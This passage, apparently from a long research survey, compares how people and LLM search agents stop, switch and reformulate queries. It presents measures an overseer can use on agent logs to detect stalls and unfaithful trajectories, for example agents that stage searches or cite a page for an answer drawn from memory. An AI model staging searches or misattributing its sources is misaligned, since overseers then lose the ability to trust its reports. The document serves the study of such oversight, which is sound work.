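If $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.3$, $A^*$ is the ratio of the two costs. A person who needs 30 seconds to write a query and 10 seconds to judge a document should read three documents per query. For an agent, the answer depends on whether cost is measured in time or money. In time, if a query and a document take about a second each, the agent should read one document per query. For money, *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath et al., 2026) prices a search call at 500 generated tokens (word fragments) and an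 input token at a quarter of a generated one, based on what commercial providers typically charge. At those prices, one search costs as much as reading 2,000 tokens, so an agent that reads 500-token passages should read four per query, which is more than the person.

Moving to another source takes an agent little time, but it can be expensive. To judge whether an agent left a source too early or too late, an overseer needs to know what the agent was trying to save, such as time or money, and a trajectory rarely includes that.

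### How people leave and stop

People don't solve these equations while browsing, and information scientists describe their stopping with much simpler rules. A person can stop after finding something good enough (satisficing), after too many useless results in a row (frustration), or when time runs out. These rules predict different search logs. Someone who satisfices stops right after a success, someone who gets frustrated stops after a run of failures, and a deadline can end either search at any point.

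Laboratory tests of patch leaving give the theorem mixed support. In one, people made words from random letter sequences and could swap a sequence for a new one when words became hard to find. They switched as their success rate declined, as the theorem suggests. They seemed to use a rule of thumb based on the time since their last word, the gap before that word, and how common the letters were. But their switching didn't depend on how much the sequences differed in quality, whereas an optimal forager's would.

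In another test, students had three minutes to type as many animal names as they could recall. They tended to name several of one kind, such as pets, before jumping to another, such as animals of the savanna. According to Scientific American's *Memory Foraging*, most jumped when optimal foraging models predicted, and those who matched the predictions most closely named the most animals. The jumps seem to be good evidence for the theorem, but they could also occur if people wander at random through a network of associated words and never decide to leave a group. *Towards a path dependent account of category fluency* (2024) points out that existing foraging and random-wandering models predict equally well when people switch. An overseer who sees an agent leave a topic at the "right" moment therefore can't infer that the agent weighed staying against leaving.

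Scholey, Apps and Humphries, in *Stochastic choice drives variability in patch foraging decisions in humans and rats*, note that optimal theories give a fixed rule for when to leave a patch, but real foragers leave at quite different times. They consider whether some randomness in the choice itself could account for this. The human baseline for leaving a patch should therefore be a wide range of times, and an agent should count as odd only if it leaves far outside that range.

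The largest body of evidence comes from search engine logs. Wang and Pleimling (2017), in *Foraging patterns in online searches*, analyzed nearly 99 million queries from the Chinese search engine Sogou in 2008 and 2011 and from Yahoo in 2010. People clicked an average of 1.7 results per query in the 2008 Sogou log, 1.4 in the 2011 Sogou log and 1.1 in the Yahoo log. On Yahoo, 75 percent of searches ended with a click on the first result. More than 99.8 percent of searches in the 2010 and 2011 logs ended on the first page of results, compared with about 96 percent in the 2008 log.

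Wang and Pleimling attribute the differences to better search engines. If that's right, the same kind of searcher leaves at a different point when the tool improves, so a baseline measured on one search engine can't be assumed to hold for another, let alone for an agent's search tool. The logs show where people stopped but not which rule they followed, because a person who clicked once and found the answer looks the same in them as one who clicked once and gave up.

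### Do language models leave patches as people do?

In the standard laboratory version of patch foraging, a participant harvests from a patch whose yield keeps falling and can move to a fresh one after a delay. No published study seems to have tested a language model on this task. *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) reports a similar experiment, but with agents that aren't language models. The agents that learned to predict the consequences of their actions came to leave patches as Charnov's theorem predicts.

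The closest equivalent for language models is the animal-naming task. Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026), in *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models*, gave it to five small open models with between 2 and 9 billion parameters. Like people, the models named a cluster of related animals and then switched to another. The researchers used a tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into the words it is likely to produce. At each point in the list, they took the 25 most strongly activated words and counted how many were animals from the current category that the model had not yet named.

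As this count fell, the probability of a switch rose sharply. In three of the four models that Leckie and colleagues could examine this way, the count also predicted switching better than the total number of animals left in the category. They could also make switching more or less frequent by altering the activations directly, so the internal signals at least partly cause the switches.

This is good evidence that a model can keep track of a patch running out. But the models were searching their own memory, where moving from pets to sea animals takes no time, so the task can't test the theorem's main prediction about travel time. The evidence also doesn't show that models switch where people do. Leckie and colleagues report that *Emerging Human-like Strategies for Semantic Memory Foraging in Large Language Models* (Lacosse, Duarte and colleagues, 2026) found that models reading people's lists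 gave low probabilities to the words at which people had switched.

People often stick with a goal after it has stopped being worthwhile, which is known as the sunk cost fallacy. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) adapted an experiment on this for language models. Participants complete goals by accepting offers of various animals, and they can abandon one goal for another. Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as persistent as people, while the other models were spread between the extremes. Qwen3 still completed fewer goals than people did, possibly because it was worse at picking the best alternative after giving one up. Because persistence varies by model, an overseer can't compare agents as a group with people.

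### Searching for too long

Xie and colleagues define over-searching as continuing to search after correctness has stopped improving, while resource use keeps rising. This is close to Charnov's condition, but they measure it across a set of questions rather than within one search. They do this because a single agent may stumble on the right answer, lose it after reading a misleading page and find it again, so no one step marks where it should have stopped.

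One study tested models on 1,188 questions. Half have no answer, such as who won the 2030 World Cup, and the correct response is to say so. When OpenAI's o4-mini was allowed more searches, its accuracy on answerable questions jumped with the first search, peaked at around seven and then stayed level, while its accuracy on unanswerable questions fell steadily. Averaged over nine models, access to search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5 to 68.8 percent, but it lowered correct refusals from 54.7 to 47.7 percent and doubled the cost per correct response.

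More reasoning didn't help o4-mini stop. Raising its reasoning effort from low to high increased its accuracy on answerable questions from 74.1 to 74.6 percent and nearly tripled the cost per correct response. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact numbers are out of date. The result on unanswerable questions still matters to overseers because a frustration rule works well in that case. People who find nothing after a few attempts often conclude that there's nothing to find, while these agents tended to keep going until something looked like an answer.

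An agent can also stay too long with one idea. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explore Before Committing*, sorted failed searches by the earliest step at which the error became unrecoverable. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are deliberately hard to find, about 78 percent of failures came from the choice of direction, before the agent had trouble reading or combining evidence. On the GAIA benchmark, about 6 percent of failures came from the choice of direction.

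For each search, Zhou and colleagues then measured the share of queries that investigated a specific candidate, and the *switch rate*, $(T-1)/N$, where $N$ is the number of queries and $T$ here is the number of stretches of consecutive queries in one direction. If an agent sends four queries about one candidate director and then two about another, the rate is 1/6. Agents succeeded most often when both measures were high. They succeeded 25 percent of the time when they investigated specific candidates but seldom switched, and 26 percent when they switched often but their queries were vague.

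These are correlations, but the researchers also built a system that starts several short searches from different hypotheses and compares the evidence before committing to one. On a small version of BrowseComp, it raised the accuracy of the model Qwen3.5-122B from 46.7 to 60 percent. Better timing can't explain the whole gain, because the system also searches more than a single agent does, though less than five separate full searches would. Still, the result suggests that an overseer should worry more about an agent that never changes direction than about one that often does.

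### The same search tool for people and agents

The best comparison of when people and agents stop searching comes from *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search* (2026), which introduced a benchmark called MADQA. It has 2,250 human-written questions on 800 PDF documents, such as financial filings, government reports and restaurant menus. About 17 percent of the questions require evidence from more than one page. The researchers gave people and agents the same keyword search engine and the same 500 test questions. Each agent search returned images of the five best-matching pages, and the agent had at most ten turns before it had to answer.

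The most accurate agent, built on Gemini 3 Pro, got 82.2 percent right, and so did the people. But people solved 54 questions that the agent missed, and the agent solved 53 that people missed. Cohen's kappa measures agreement, with 0 meaning that two searchers agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 meaning that they always agree. It was 0.24 between people and this agent, compared with about 0.43 between models of similar accuracy. When only the people failed, it was mostly because they misread a page they had found. When only the agent failed, it was as often because it hadn't found the right document as because it had misread it. An overseer who used human results to judge which questions were hard for this agent would therefore have been misled, even though the overall scores were the same.

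**Measuring effort against success.** To compare how people and agents spend their effort, the paper uses the *Kuiper statistic*. Sort a searcher's questions from fewest steps to most. Then go down the list keeping a running total, adding $1 - \bar{y}$ for each correct answer and subtracting $\bar{y}$ for each wrong one, where $\bar{y}$ is the searcher's overall accuracy. With $y_j$ equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one,

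$$D_k = \sum_{j=1}^{k} (y_j - \bar{y}), \qquad K = \max_k D_k - \min_k D_k$$

where the total starts at $D_0 = 0$. Suppose two searchers each answer six questions and get three right, so $\bar{y} = 0.5$.

| Questions, from fewest steps to most | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | $K$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's answers | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | |
| Ann's running total | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
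| Ben's answers | right | wrong | right | wrong | right | wrong | |
| Ben's running total | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

All of Ann's long searches failed, so her total rises high before it falls. Ben's long searches went about as well as his short ones.

On this measure of how much success depended on the number of steps taken, people scored 14.6 and the agents scored between 22.9 and 73.2. The Gemini agent with the same search tool and the same accuracy as the people scored 25.8. With 500 questions and 82 percent accuracy, a searcher whose success was unrelated to effort would score about 10 by chance, so people's success barely depended on how many steps they took. The agents' success did depend on it, and the paper concludes that they spend much of their effort on questions they end up failing.

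That conclusion fits the evidence on over-searching, but a low score doesn't prove good judgment about when to stop, because an agent can also get one by giving up. The agent built on GPT-4.1 Nano scored 28.6, better than Claude Sonnet 4.5's 35.1, but it declined to answer 48 percent of the questions and got under 20 percent right. A sensible searcher could also get a high score by putting more effort into hard questions, which take more steps and go wrong more often. The paper recommends reading the statistic together with accuracy.

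**Changing the query.** The paper also measured how much each query differed in meaning from the one before, on a scale where 0 means no change. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.38 and GPT-4.1 Nano 0.10, and across systems, larger changes went with higher accuracy. In foraging terms, a small rewording keeps an agent in the same patch, and GPT-4.1 Nano mostly stayed there. When its first query missed the right document, it later found it in 12 percent of cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro did so in more than 90 percent, about as often as people. This doesn't show that larger changes improve accuracy, since stronger models may both change their queries more and answer more accurately.

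**The "cold start".** The paper claims that people answer about 50 percent of questions correctly on their first query, while Gemini 3 Pro answers only 12 percent and makes up the difference with a lot of extra searching. Worse first queries can't by themselves explain that 38-point gap, because the agent's first query found the right document about 70 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for people.

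Part of the gap between 50 and 12 percent probably comes from when the agent answers, because both figures count only correct answers given within one step. In the agent's published procedure, each turn is either a search or an answer, so an agent that searches once and then answers has used two turns. If the limit counts these turns, the 12 percent would be answers given without any search. That would fit another of the paper's results, in which six models that had to guess without seeing any documents got between 9 and 15 percent right. Even if the limit counts only searches, a Gemini agent that found the right page with its first search and ran a second to check it would seem to have started badly.

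People seem to have stopped searching quickly. They were right on 86.4 percent of the questions they answered after one query. If those correct answers make up 50 percent of the test, people must have stopped after one query on almost six questions in ten. A satisficer would behave this way, and it worked well here. So the cold start may largely be a difference in when people and agents stop searching.

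That is only part of it, however. Gemini had the best first queries of the agents. Most of the others missed the right document with their first query on 250 to 380 of the 500 questions, compared with 118 for people, so they did start out worse than people.

### Reading a decision to leave from a log

An overseer needs a definition of leaving that works on a log of queries and documents. Huo, Parry and colleagues (2026), in *A Sequential Decision Framework for Evaluating LLM-Guided Search*, provide one. They treat a search as a growing set of ranked lists, with a pointer in each list that marks how far down the agent has read. At every step, the agent does one of two things:

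- *select* a list and read its next unseen document;
- *spawn* a new list, usually by writing a new query, and read its first document.

Leaving a patch is then a spawn, or a select from a different list. Suppose an agent looking for Nolan's birthplace sends a query, reads the top three results, sends a second query, reads one result and then goes back to the fourth result of the first query. The log is spawn, select 1, select 1, spawn, select 1. The agent left the first list after three documents and later returned to it. Returning takes an agent little effort, but the basic marginal value theorem doesn't allow for it.

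People's simple stopping rules carry over easily to automated search. In one of Huo and colleagues' experiments, the system follows a frustration rule, starting a new list after finding five irrelevant documents. Under another strategy, *move-to-front*, the system prepares several queries in advance and reads from one list of results until it finds an irrelevant document, then tries the next list. When the researchers ended every search after a set number of consecutive irrelevant documents, move-to-front found the largest share of the relevant documents with all four search engines they tried, and reading down a single list found the smallest.

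Huo and colleagues treat the effort of retrieving a new list as negligible, so the success of move-to-front, which leaves a list after one miss, is roughly what Charnov's theorem predicts. But two other differences may have affected the comparison. Move-to-front had its queries written all at once, and it read more documents before stopping because a hit in any list reset the count of failures. The result still shows that a search can work well when it switches constantly between lists, even if it looks erratic in a log.

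With this notation, an overseer could take many trajectories from one agent, pick out every list in which the agent read at least, say, three documents, and work out how often it left right after the third, depending on how many of the three were useless. An agent that uses its results should leave more often when more of them were useless, whether it is patient or hasty overall. An agent that has the answer from the start has less reason to respond to its results, so a flat pattern, in which it leaves equally often however many were useless, would be worth investigating. Nobody seems to have tested this on agents known to be staging their searches. A faithful agent that always reads five results per query would also produce a flat pattern, because it never leaves after the third result and always leaves after the fifth, regardless of how useful they were. A three-query search is too short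 to produce any pattern.

The method also needs a search tool that lets the agent choose whether to keep looking through its results. The MADQA agent received five pages at once and had no command for seeing the sixth, so it could only search again or answer. The main decision left to examine in such an agent is when it stops, and Huo and colleagues' framework has no separate action for stopping. An overseer would have to add one, and could then count how many documents the agent read after the correct answer first appeared in its results. If the biography has already named London, the agent may be sensible to check one more page, but it would need a reason to read twenty more.

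## How do people rewrite their queries, and how do agents?

A searcher who finds nothing useful in a list of results can read further down the list or write a new query. Search agents nearly always write a new query. An overseer can see how each query differs from the last, a change called *query reformulation*, even when a log contains no reasoning. Information scientists have sorted people's reformulations into types since the 1970s, and two large studies from 2026 do the same for agents. Agents seem to rewrite more drastically than people and return to earlier queries more often, but part of the difference comes from how researchers built the logs. Query sequences are better evidence that a search has stalled than that it is unfaithful.

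### Tactics and berrypicking

*Information search tactics* (Bates, 1979) describes searching as a series of moves and names 29 of them. Several change the words of the query. According to AcaWiki's page on the paper, "Super" means switching to a broader term, "Sub" to a more specific one, and "Relate" to one at the same level. Someone searching for "British film directors" could go up to "British artists", down to "British horror directors" or across to "British screenwriters". "Trace" means looking through the results already found for better terms.

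In *The design of browsing and berrypicking techniques for the online search interface*, Bates (1989) argued that what people find during a search often changes what they are looking for, so their queries keep evolving. They also collect what they need a piece at a time from many places, which Bates called *berrypicking*. Most researchers at the time still tested search systems as if a person had one fixed need, typed one query and received one set of documents.

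The search agent in the Joker example was berrypicking, since each of its three queries contributed one fact, but its question never changed. A person who looks up Christopher Nolan's birthplace may get curious about student film societies and spend an hour on them, while an agent that did this would have lost track of its task. On an open-ended research task, an overseer can't be as sure that a change of direction is a mistake, because the evidence may justify it.

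Bates also pointed out that typing subject terms is only one way to search. Scholars follow footnotes, look up who has cited a paper, and scan the shelf next to a useful book. In a survey Bates cites, over 87 percent of social science faculty said they got references from abstracting journals (the subject indexes of the time) only occasionally, rarely or never. A baseline made from query logs leaves out these other ways of searching.

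### Labeling a session by hand

Researchers who study millions of queries need a program to label how people reformulate them. Huang and Efthimiadis (2009), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Query Reformulation Strategies in Web Search Logs*, combined earlier classifications into 13 types of reformulation, such as adding words, correcting the spelling or expanding an acronym. They wrote a rule for each type and applied the rules to 36 million queries that the internet company AOL released in 2006. On a sample that they also labeled by hand, 98 percent of the query pairs that the program labeled as reformulations were correct, but it found only 61 percent of all reformulations. Over half of the misses they examined were rephrasings like "easy raspberry mousse" to "cool whip mousse", where a reader has to understand the words to see the connection.

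They also found that the same type of reformulation can work well or badly depending on what happened before it. If people had clicked a result of their first query, replacing a word with a related one led to another click three times as often as to no click. If they hadn't clicked anything, the same change led to no click more often than to a click. Correcting the spelling helped when they hadn't clicked anything. An overseer who looks only at the queries, not the results in between, therefore can't tell a good reformulation from a bad one.

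The two main studies of agents label moves differently. Pezzuti and colleagues compare the wording of queries and use seven states: *start*, *add* (the previous query with more words), *remove* (the previous query with fewer), *repeat* (the previous query again), *return* (an exact copy of an older query), *change* (anything else) and *end*. *Agentic Search in the Wild* compares the meaning of neighboring queries and uses four labels: narrowing, broadening, exploration (a sideways move within the topic) and repetition. Here is an invented search for Nolan's birthplace, labeled both ways.

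| | Query | By wording | By meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nolan birthplace | start | |
| 2 | Christopher Nolan birthplace | add | narrowing |
| 3 | where was Christopher Nolan born | change | repetition |
| 4 | Christopher Nolan parents | change | exploration |
| 5 | Christopher Nolan birthplace | return | exploration |
| 6 | Christopher Nolan | remove | broadening |
| 7 | Christopher Nolan | repeat | repetition |
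| | (the agent answers) | end | |

Both sets of labels can miss repetition. Query 3 means the same thing as query 2, but by wording it gets the same label as query 4, which seeks new information. Query 5 is an exact copy of query 2, but by meaning it counts as exploration because it differs from query 4. If an agent alternated between "Christopher Nolan parents" and "Christopher Nolan birthplace" a hundred times, labeling by meaning would count all of it as exploration.

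### Sessions as chains of moves

Once every query has a label, a session becomes a chain of moves, and one can estimate how likely each move is to follow another. Pass, Chowdhury and Torgeson (2006), in *A picture of search*, did this for people, using data from AOL, where two of them worked. If $n_{ab}$ is the number of times move $b$ directly follows move $a$ in a log, then

$$P(b \mid a) = \frac{n_{ab}}{\sum_c n_{ac}}$$

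In the table above, labeled by wording, a *change* is followed once by another *change* and once by a *return*, so each follows a *change* with probability 1/2. The grid of all these probabilities is called a *transition matrix*.

This is a Markov model, so the next move depends only on the current one. It can't represent a searcher who gets more repetitive as the search goes on, or one who reacts to bad results, because the state includes neither the length of the search so far nor the results.

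Pezzuti and colleagues built the same kind of matrix for agents. They used three small open agents, two of which were versions of Search-R1, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The third was AutoRefine, a 3-billion-parameter agent that summarizes what it has retrieved before going on. The agents worked on about 205,000 questions from three public collections, one each of multi-step questions, short factual questions and open-ended research questions. These agents write a tag to start a search, and the researchers' software detected the tags as the model wrote them, so a run that crashed before answering still left a record. The researchers call the resulting dataset the Agentic Search Queryset, or ASQ.

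In the 2006 matrix, people most often moved to *start*, *repeat* and *change*, in that order. The agents most often moved to *end*, *change* and *return*. The 7-billion-parameter agent added or removed words only in its first few steps, and began to repeat itself at the third step. Later, it tended to alternate between changing the query completely and returning to an old one. Pezzuti and colleagues interpret this as trial and error, in which the agent tries something different and falls back on an old query when that fails. The agents returned to old queries less on multi-step questions, which resembled those they had trained on. Better ranking of the search results barely changed the matrix.

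The 186-step run, compared with people's two or three reformulations, came from the 3-billion-parameter version of Search-R1. That agent averaged fewer than one search per question, so it usually answered without searching. The larger version averaged between one and about two searches, depending on the questions, and its longest run had 85 steps. Runs this long were very unusual even for these agents.

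### How much of the contrast is real?

We can learn little about how agents search from two of the differences. *Start* recurs in the 2006 data because people's sessions can cover several tasks. An agent's run can only start once, and if it usually takes one or two queries, *end* will be among its most common moves. Pezzuti and colleagues make this point themselves.

They also note that *repeat* means different things for people and agents. In the human data, a repeat is a click on "show more results", which brings up documents the person hasn't seen. When an agent sends the same query again to the same search tool, it usually gets the same documents. A fairer comparison would be with an agent that asks for more results. The pattern is also out of date for people, who almost never went past the first page of results in Wang and Pleimling's logs from 2010 and 2011.

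The AOL data also has problems. Huang and Efthimiadis found that the median time between two identical queries was one second, and they suspect that computers sent some of these repeats. They also had trouble deciding where one search ended and the next began. Someone who types "american airlines" and then "delta airlines" may be comparing prices or doing two unrelated searches.

That leaves *change* and *return*. *Change* is hard to interpret because it includes rewordings like query 3. On the open-ended questions, queries from the same run shared 83 percent of their words on average, which means many of the agents' rewrites can't have been drastic. The agents' frequent returns to old queries look more like a real difference. Most of these returns probably come from a small number of runs stuck in long loops, though, because exact repeats of any kind made up only 5 percent of agents' queries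 on the same questions, compared with 12 percent for people.

*Investigating Query Reformulation Behavior of Search Users* (2019) could provide a newer human baseline. It uses more than 5.3 million sessions from a commercial search engine to study, among other things, how people's reformulations change during a session. An overseer judging long searches would need to compare them with this pattern of change, which a single transition matrix can't show.

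### Fourteen million searches by unknown agents

*Agentic Search in the Wild* has far more data than ASQ but much less information about where the data came from. It uses 14.44 million requests logged from June to December 2025 by DeepResearchGym, a free search service for developers of research agents. Each log entry includes the query, the time, the number of documents requested and the sender's IP address, but not the model, its instructions, its reasoning or its answer.

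The log doesn't mark session boundaries, so the researchers inferred them. They had GPT-5-nano judge whether pairs of queries belonged to the same research task, and trained a small classifier on about 200,000 of these judgments. The classifier then added each new query to the best-matching recent session from the same address, or started a new session if nothing matched well or more than ten minutes had passed. This produced 3.97 million sessions, 48 percent of which had only one query, compared with about 78 percent in older logs of human web searches.

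GPT-5-nano also labeled about 340,000 moves, using only the two queries in each. A second model gave the same label in 95 percent of the 2,000 cases it checked. The last column of the table shows the average overlap between the two sets of results, which is the number of documents they share divided by the number of distinct documents across both sets.

| Move | Share of moves | Example from the log | Overlap in results |
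|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 37% | Headquarters of Oberoi Hotels → Parent company of Oberoi Hotels | 7% |
| Repetition | 32% | Handi-Snacks parent company → Who owns Handi-Snacks | 78% |
| Narrowing | 22% | Recent climate data Durban → Average temperature in Durban 2025 | 23% |
| Broadening | 9% | Key events that ended Hitler's dictatorship → Hitler's dictatorship | 23% |

Agents rarely broadened a query, and when they did, they narrowed it again in the next move nearly half the time. Almost a third of moves were repetitions, which mostly brought back documents the agent already had. The service returns up to 100 results per query, so an agent could have asked for more results instead, but agents changed the number requested in only 1.35 percent of sessions. Most sessions used 1, 5 or 10 throughout, presumably because a developer had fixed the number in advance.

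Repetition was most common in fact-seeking sessions, at 34 percent of moves, compared with 18 percent in sessions that required reasoning. In the fact-seeking sessions, it rose to 42.7 percent by the ninth step. This suggests that agents get stuck as a search goes on, but because only sessions that lasted that long contribute to the later figures, the share would also rise if repetitive searches take longer, even if no single agent became more repetitive. The researchers also labeled only sessions with two to ten queries, which excludes the long ones, where loops are most likely.

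The shares may also be misleading. The requests came from just 558 internet addresses, about 26,000 per address, so a few programs could account for much of the traffic. Developers who train or test an agent often run the same question many times at once. If they did that here, the method could have merged those runs into one session, and their near-identical queries would look like one agent repeating itself. An agent that sends five rewordings in one batch also hasn't seen any results, so it can't be reacting to a failure, but the labels treat the five queries as a sequence. The researchers checked for overlap with four well-known benchmarks and found very little, but those four don't include HotpotQA or Natural Questions, two question sets that developers use to train small search agents.

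*Agentic Search in the Wild* also traces where new query terms come from, which is more useful for judging whether an agent used its search results than whether its search stalled.

### Do stronger agents repeat themselves less?

Several studies from August and September 2026 cover more capable agents. They test whether the loops in the earlier data are typical, but none compares these agents with people step by step.

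In the conversations that Amani and colleagues collected from users of commercial chatbots, the average number of queries per search ranged from 1.8 for Claude to 4.6 for Grok. Queries became more specific from one round to the next, adding exact dates, places and names, which the researchers contrast with repeating similar searches. But these were everyday requests, many probably much easier than benchmark questions, so the agents had fewer chances to get stuck.

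The questions in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* are much harder. Redundant queries were rare there too, but they were a sign of failure, and the best agents sent far fewer. GLM 5.1, the most accurate of the six agents, got 74 percent of the questions right with a median of 14 searches, while gpt-oss-120b, the least accurate, got 38 percent right with a median of 33. Apart from avoiding redundancy, no style of rewriting was clearly best. Some agents often changed direction, while others settled on a candidate and checked it.

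An agent can also keep retrieving the same documents without repeating a query. In *ITER*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyzed 26,482 trajectories of Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent built for long searches. All ten documents returned by the first search were new, compared with an average of 7.6 in the second, 6.6 in the third, and 3.9 from the eighth onward. Over half of the documents the agent had already opened came back in a later search, and 44 percent of the time they were at the top of the list.

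This is partly due to the search tool, which ordinarily ranks documents by the current query without considering what the agent has already read. Chen and colleagues trained a tool that also uses the user's question, the agent's latest reasoning and its earlier queries. With this tool, the same agent succeeded on 78.7 percent of the questions in one benchmark, compared with 72.0 percent when the tool was trained to use only the current query. An overseer who sees the same pages coming back therefore can't assume the agent is searching badly.

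### Measuring a stall

In *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate*, Soudani, Lingg and colleagues (2026) tested when further searching stops helping. At each step, they asked the agent for its answer so far in a separate branch, so that the main search could continue undisturbed. Most of the seven agents came close to their final accuracy after several steps but kept searching. In one example, the answer was available at step 8, but the agent didn't stop until step 23. Two agents, GLM-4.7 and Tongyi DeepResearch, kept improving gradually.

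They propose several warning signals that don't require knowing the right answer. Two of them need only the queries and results:

$$\text{Nov}_t = \frac{|D_t \setminus D_{1:t-1}|}{|D_t|} \qquad\qquad \text{Div}_t = 1 - \cos(e_t, e_{t-1})$$

$\text{Nov}_t$, or novelty, is the share of the documents $D_t$ returned at step $t$ that no earlier step returned. $\text{Div}_t$, or diversity, measures how much the query's meaning changed. The list of numbers $e_t$ represents the meaning of the query at step $t$. Suppose an agent goes from "Christopher Nolan birthplace" to "where was Christopher Nolan born" and gets five documents, four of which it has already seen. Novelty is 0.2, and diversity is close to zero.

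An overseer can learn more from the two measures together than from either alone. If both are low, the agent is rewording a query that has already failed. If diversity is high and novelty is low, the agent is trying new angles, but the tool keeps returning the same pages or there is nothing else to find. An agent that has strayed off topic to Batman toys would score high on both, so Soudani and colleagues also track how close each query is to the original question and how many of the question's requirements the agent has covered.

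They then built a controller that uses these signals to direct an agent to continue, change course or stop. On a benchmark of hard questions, it saved an average of 14 searches per question and improved accuracy by an average of 3 percent. This is decent evidence that the signals identify wasted steps, but it isn't a pure test because the controller also redirects the agent, which may help even when the agent isn't stuck.

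An overseer can compute novelty and diversity from any log that records queries and document identifiers, without a human baseline. But the threshold for concern should depend on the agent and on how far along the search is. Finding only four new documents out of ten would be alarming at the second search, but it was normal for Tongyi DeepResearch from the eighth onward. Returning to an exact earlier query is a stronger warning sign, at least if the document collection hasn't changed and the agent still has the old results in its context. An overseer can learn little from a large number of queries or a complete rewrite without seeing the results, since a hard question can require either.

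### Stalled but honest

Repeated queries are a poor sign that an agent's trajectory is unfaithful. An agent might search for "Christopher Nolan birthplace" six times, get only film reviews, and report that it couldn't find the answer. That agent has stalled, but its whole trajectory is faithful. An agent that already had the answer would have little reason to stall.

Repetition can also be deliberate. *Agentic Search in the Wild* acknowledges that its logs can't distinguish a stuck agent from one that is checking its evidence. In Soudani and colleagues' study, some agents kept going after they could answer. They would also look stalled, although their earlier steps may well have produced the answer.

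An overseer can learn more about faithfulness from a stall by also looking at how the search ends. If the last ten searches returned nothing new and the agent then says it found nothing, the overseer has little to investigate. If the agent confidently answers "London", the overseer should check whether any page or snippet in the log mentions London as Nolan's birthplace. If one does, the agent probably wasted some searches after finding the answer. If none does and the log is complete, the answer must have come from the model's memory or a guess, even if the agent cites a page for it.

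## Can each query and each claim be traced to something the agent read?

The query "Christopher Nolan birthplace" contains a name that the user in the Joker example never typed. The name could have come from an earlier result, but if nothing in a complete record mentioned Nolan, the agent most likely supplied it from memory. The *provenance* of a query term or a claim is the source that an overseer can show it came from. Researchers first traced query terms in human searches, where about half of the new terms had no visible source. The figures for agents look similar, but the main measure counts many coincidental matches and leaves out the user's question. Tracing is most useful when it shows that a rare term, such as a name, has no source.

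### Where people get new query terms

Eickhoff, Teevan and colleagues studied whether people learn while they search in *Lessons from the Journey* (2014). They took 26.4 million sessions by 2.1 million people from a popular search engine's logs for February 2013. They then used cue phrases such as "how to" and "what is" to pick out about 800,000 sessions in which people seemed to be trying to learn something. For each word a person added to a query, they checked whether it had appeared in the snippets on the previous page of results or on the pages the person had just visited.

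| Where the added term had appeared | How-to sessions | Fact-finding sessions | Other sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result snippets | 23% | 26% | 27% |
| Pages visited for under 30 seconds | 12% | 10% | 13% |
| Pages visited for 30 seconds or more | 44% | 45% | 41% |
| None of these | 49% | 49% | 52% |

The columns add up to more than 100 percent because a term can appear in several places. Pages that people stayed on contained about four times as many of the added terms as pages they left quickly. This is consistent with people picking up words by reading, but the pages they stayed on may also be longer and so contain more words of every kind.

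A log can't show whether anyone noticed a word, so for *An Eye-Tracking Study of Query Reformulation* (2015), Eickhoff, Dungs and Tran recorded the eye movements of 10 students over 30 searches, mostly on medical topics. One student, who was asking how aspirin affects heart disease, read a paragraph about compounds called prostaglandins and then added "prostaglandin" to the query. Of all the terms the students added, 43 percent had appeared earlier on a page or in a list of results, but the students had looked at only about half of those, or 21 percent of all added terms.

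Exact matching also misses cases where someone reads "physician" and types "doctor". Among words that didn't exactly match a query term, the students looked at 49 percent of those closest in meaning to one and 9 percent of those most distant. So some of the terms that seemed to come from "nowhere" probably came from reading.

An overseer who flagged every query with an untraceable term would often flag ordinary people's searches. The eye-tracking result doesn't apply directly to agents, since a language model processes everything in its context window. But a similar gap arises whenever a log includes results that never entered the context, as with the Wikipedia agent, which received only 10 of the 50 paragraphs in its context.

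### The Context-driven Term Adoption Rate

*Agentic Search in the Wild* adapts this kind of tracing to agents with a measure called the Context-driven Term Adoption Rate, or CTAR. It is the share of a query's new terms that appear in evidence the agent has already retrieved. Let $\text{Terms}(x)$ be the set of distinct words in a text $x$, leaving out very common ones such as "the". The new terms in query $q_{k+1}$ are those missing from the query before it:

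$$N = \text{Terms}(q_{k+1}) \setminus \text{Terms}(q_k)$$

If $E_i$ is the text of the documents that the search tool returned for query $i$, then

$$\text{CTAR}_k = \frac{\left| N \cap \left( \text{Terms}(E_1) \cup \dots \cup \text{Terms}(E_k) \right) \right|}{|N|}$$

A stricter version uses only the latest results, $E_k$. The logs didn't include the documents, so the researchers sent the logged queries to the search service again. The service searches fixed collections of web pages, so this is a reasonable way to recover what it had returned.

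In the Joker example, the agent's first query was "Heath Ledger Joker film" and its second was "The Dark Knight 2008 director". The new terms in the second query are "dark", "knight", "2008" and "director". If the first results contained all of these except "director", the query's CTAR is 3/4. The third query, "Christopher Nolan birthplace", has three new terms. If earlier results contained "Christopher" and "Nolan" but not "birthplace", its CTAR is 2/3. The missing words, "director" and "birthplace", obviously come from the user's question.

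The averages for real agents differ a lot by type of move.

| Move | Traced to any earlier results | Traced to the latest results |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowing | 78.35% | 70.93% |
| Exploration | 69.59% | 60.14% |
| Broadening | 52.95% | 49.44% |
| Repetition | 20.92% | 19.77% |
| All moves | 54.35% | 48.54% |

The 54.35 percent for agents covers the full text of every document returned, while the roughly 50 percent for people covers snippets and a few clicked pages, so the similar figures don't show that agents pick up words as people do. The researchers say that a high CTAR doesn't show that the evidence prompted the query, and that a low one doesn't show that the agent ignored it. They propose it as an easily computed signal for audits, so auditors need to know what else can change the score.

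### What else moves the score

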